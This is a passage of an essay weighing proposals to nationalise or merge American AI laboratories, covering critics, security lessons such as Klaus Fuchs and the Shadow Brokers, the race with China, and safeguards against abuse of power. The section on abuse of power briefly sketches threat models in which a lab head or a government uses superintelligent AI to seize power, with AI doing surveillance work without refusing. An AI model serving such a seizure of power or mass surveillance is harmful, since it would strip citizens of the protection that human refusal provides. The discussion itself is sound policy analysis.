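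In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. He cites an Anthropic researcher who still works on AI despite putting the chance that it will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. He also attacks a draft law, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might kill more than 50 people. He treats this as permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair, since smaller harms would not become legal just because regulators could not use this power against them. His complaint that the public cannot see inside the laboratories is harder to dismiss, because even the European Commission learned of some incidents from the press.

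### Who opposes it

Adam Thierer opposes any government ownership of AI companies, even small stakes. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes markets as a process of discovery in which companies try different ideas and customers choose between them. If the government owned the laboratories, officials would have to decide which technical approaches and uses deserved support. He prefers to address the harm AI may do through broad taxes and general regulation. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has also warned against nationalisation, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026).

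Other critics worry more about centralising AI development than about state ownership. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argued in 2024 that merging Western AI development into one project would probably be a mistake. They were unsure whether it would improve security or make the race with China less intense, but they expected it to concentrate power.

### Security and speed

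Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project, because no private company can withstand China's intelligence services without help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, but warns that a national project would be hard to secure.

Governments also lose secrets. Klaus Fuchs passed on details of the atomic bomb while working on the Manhattan Project, despite its tight security. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. The tools were files, like model weights, and criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

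A merged project would have fewer sites to guard, but a single theft could expose everything. The government could vet staff and protect data centres without owning the laboratories, as it does with companies that build stealth aircraft. Security is therefore a stronger argument for strict conditions on private laboratories than for a takeover.

A merged project could work faster by using several companies' chips for one training run. But merging would take time, since researchers would need security clearances and might have to relocate. Anthropic's security check for Pentagon work took 18 months. Aschenbrenner himself expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was before the Manhattan Project, when the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of about $6,000.

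Thierer's point about discovery also applies here. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI did much to show what it could do. A single project might have put its money into something else.

### The race with China

A single project could slow down for safety without losing ground to an American competitor. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead. The lead has averaged about seven months, so a three-month delay to test a worrying model would use up almost half of it.

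But the people who want a government project mostly want it in order to develop AI faster. The commission proposed a programme for "racing to" artificial general intelligence, and Aschenbrenner wants to beat authoritarian states. Officials who had promised Congress that they would win the race would find it hard to announce a pause.

An American takeover might also lead China to speed up its AI development. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit the military, and a takeover would seem to confirm this. Beijing has less need to take over its own laboratories, because it can already steer them through licences, state purchasing and access to chips. It also risks losing its best researchers if it goes further. According to the article, China would probably consider seizure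 only in extreme conditions, such as a war over Taiwan or a vital laboratory that refused to follow orders.

### Abuse of power

Supporters and opponents of nationalisation both fear that someone will use advanced AI to seize power, but they disagree about who. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a private laboratory with a superintelligent system could overthrow the government. He trusts the state more because courts, elections and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries.

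Some of those restraints depend on the government needing people. A president who wants to spy on political opponents needs analysts to read their messages, some of whom may refuse or talk to a journalist. AI could do the analysts' work without refusing. Anthropic turned the government down over mass surveillance, but no outside company could do that if the government also owned the only laboratory capable of building such systems.

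Competition between private companies is not a reliable safeguard either, since the Pentagon quickly turned to OpenAI after Anthropic's refusal. But Anthropic could at least defend that refusal in court, while a state laboratory would have no contract to negotiate and no reason to sue.

Congress could write some protections into the law that created the project, such as requiring several branches of government to approve dangerous uses, giving inspectors access to the training records and keeping the safety regulator separate from the laboratory. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a project under direct US government control.

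Congress could also set an end date, as it did when it required the government to return the wartime railways within 21 months of the peace treaty. Aschenbrenner would let private companies back in once the world had "stabilized", but he offers no test for this, and the officials controlling the most powerful AI would probably decide whether it had happened.
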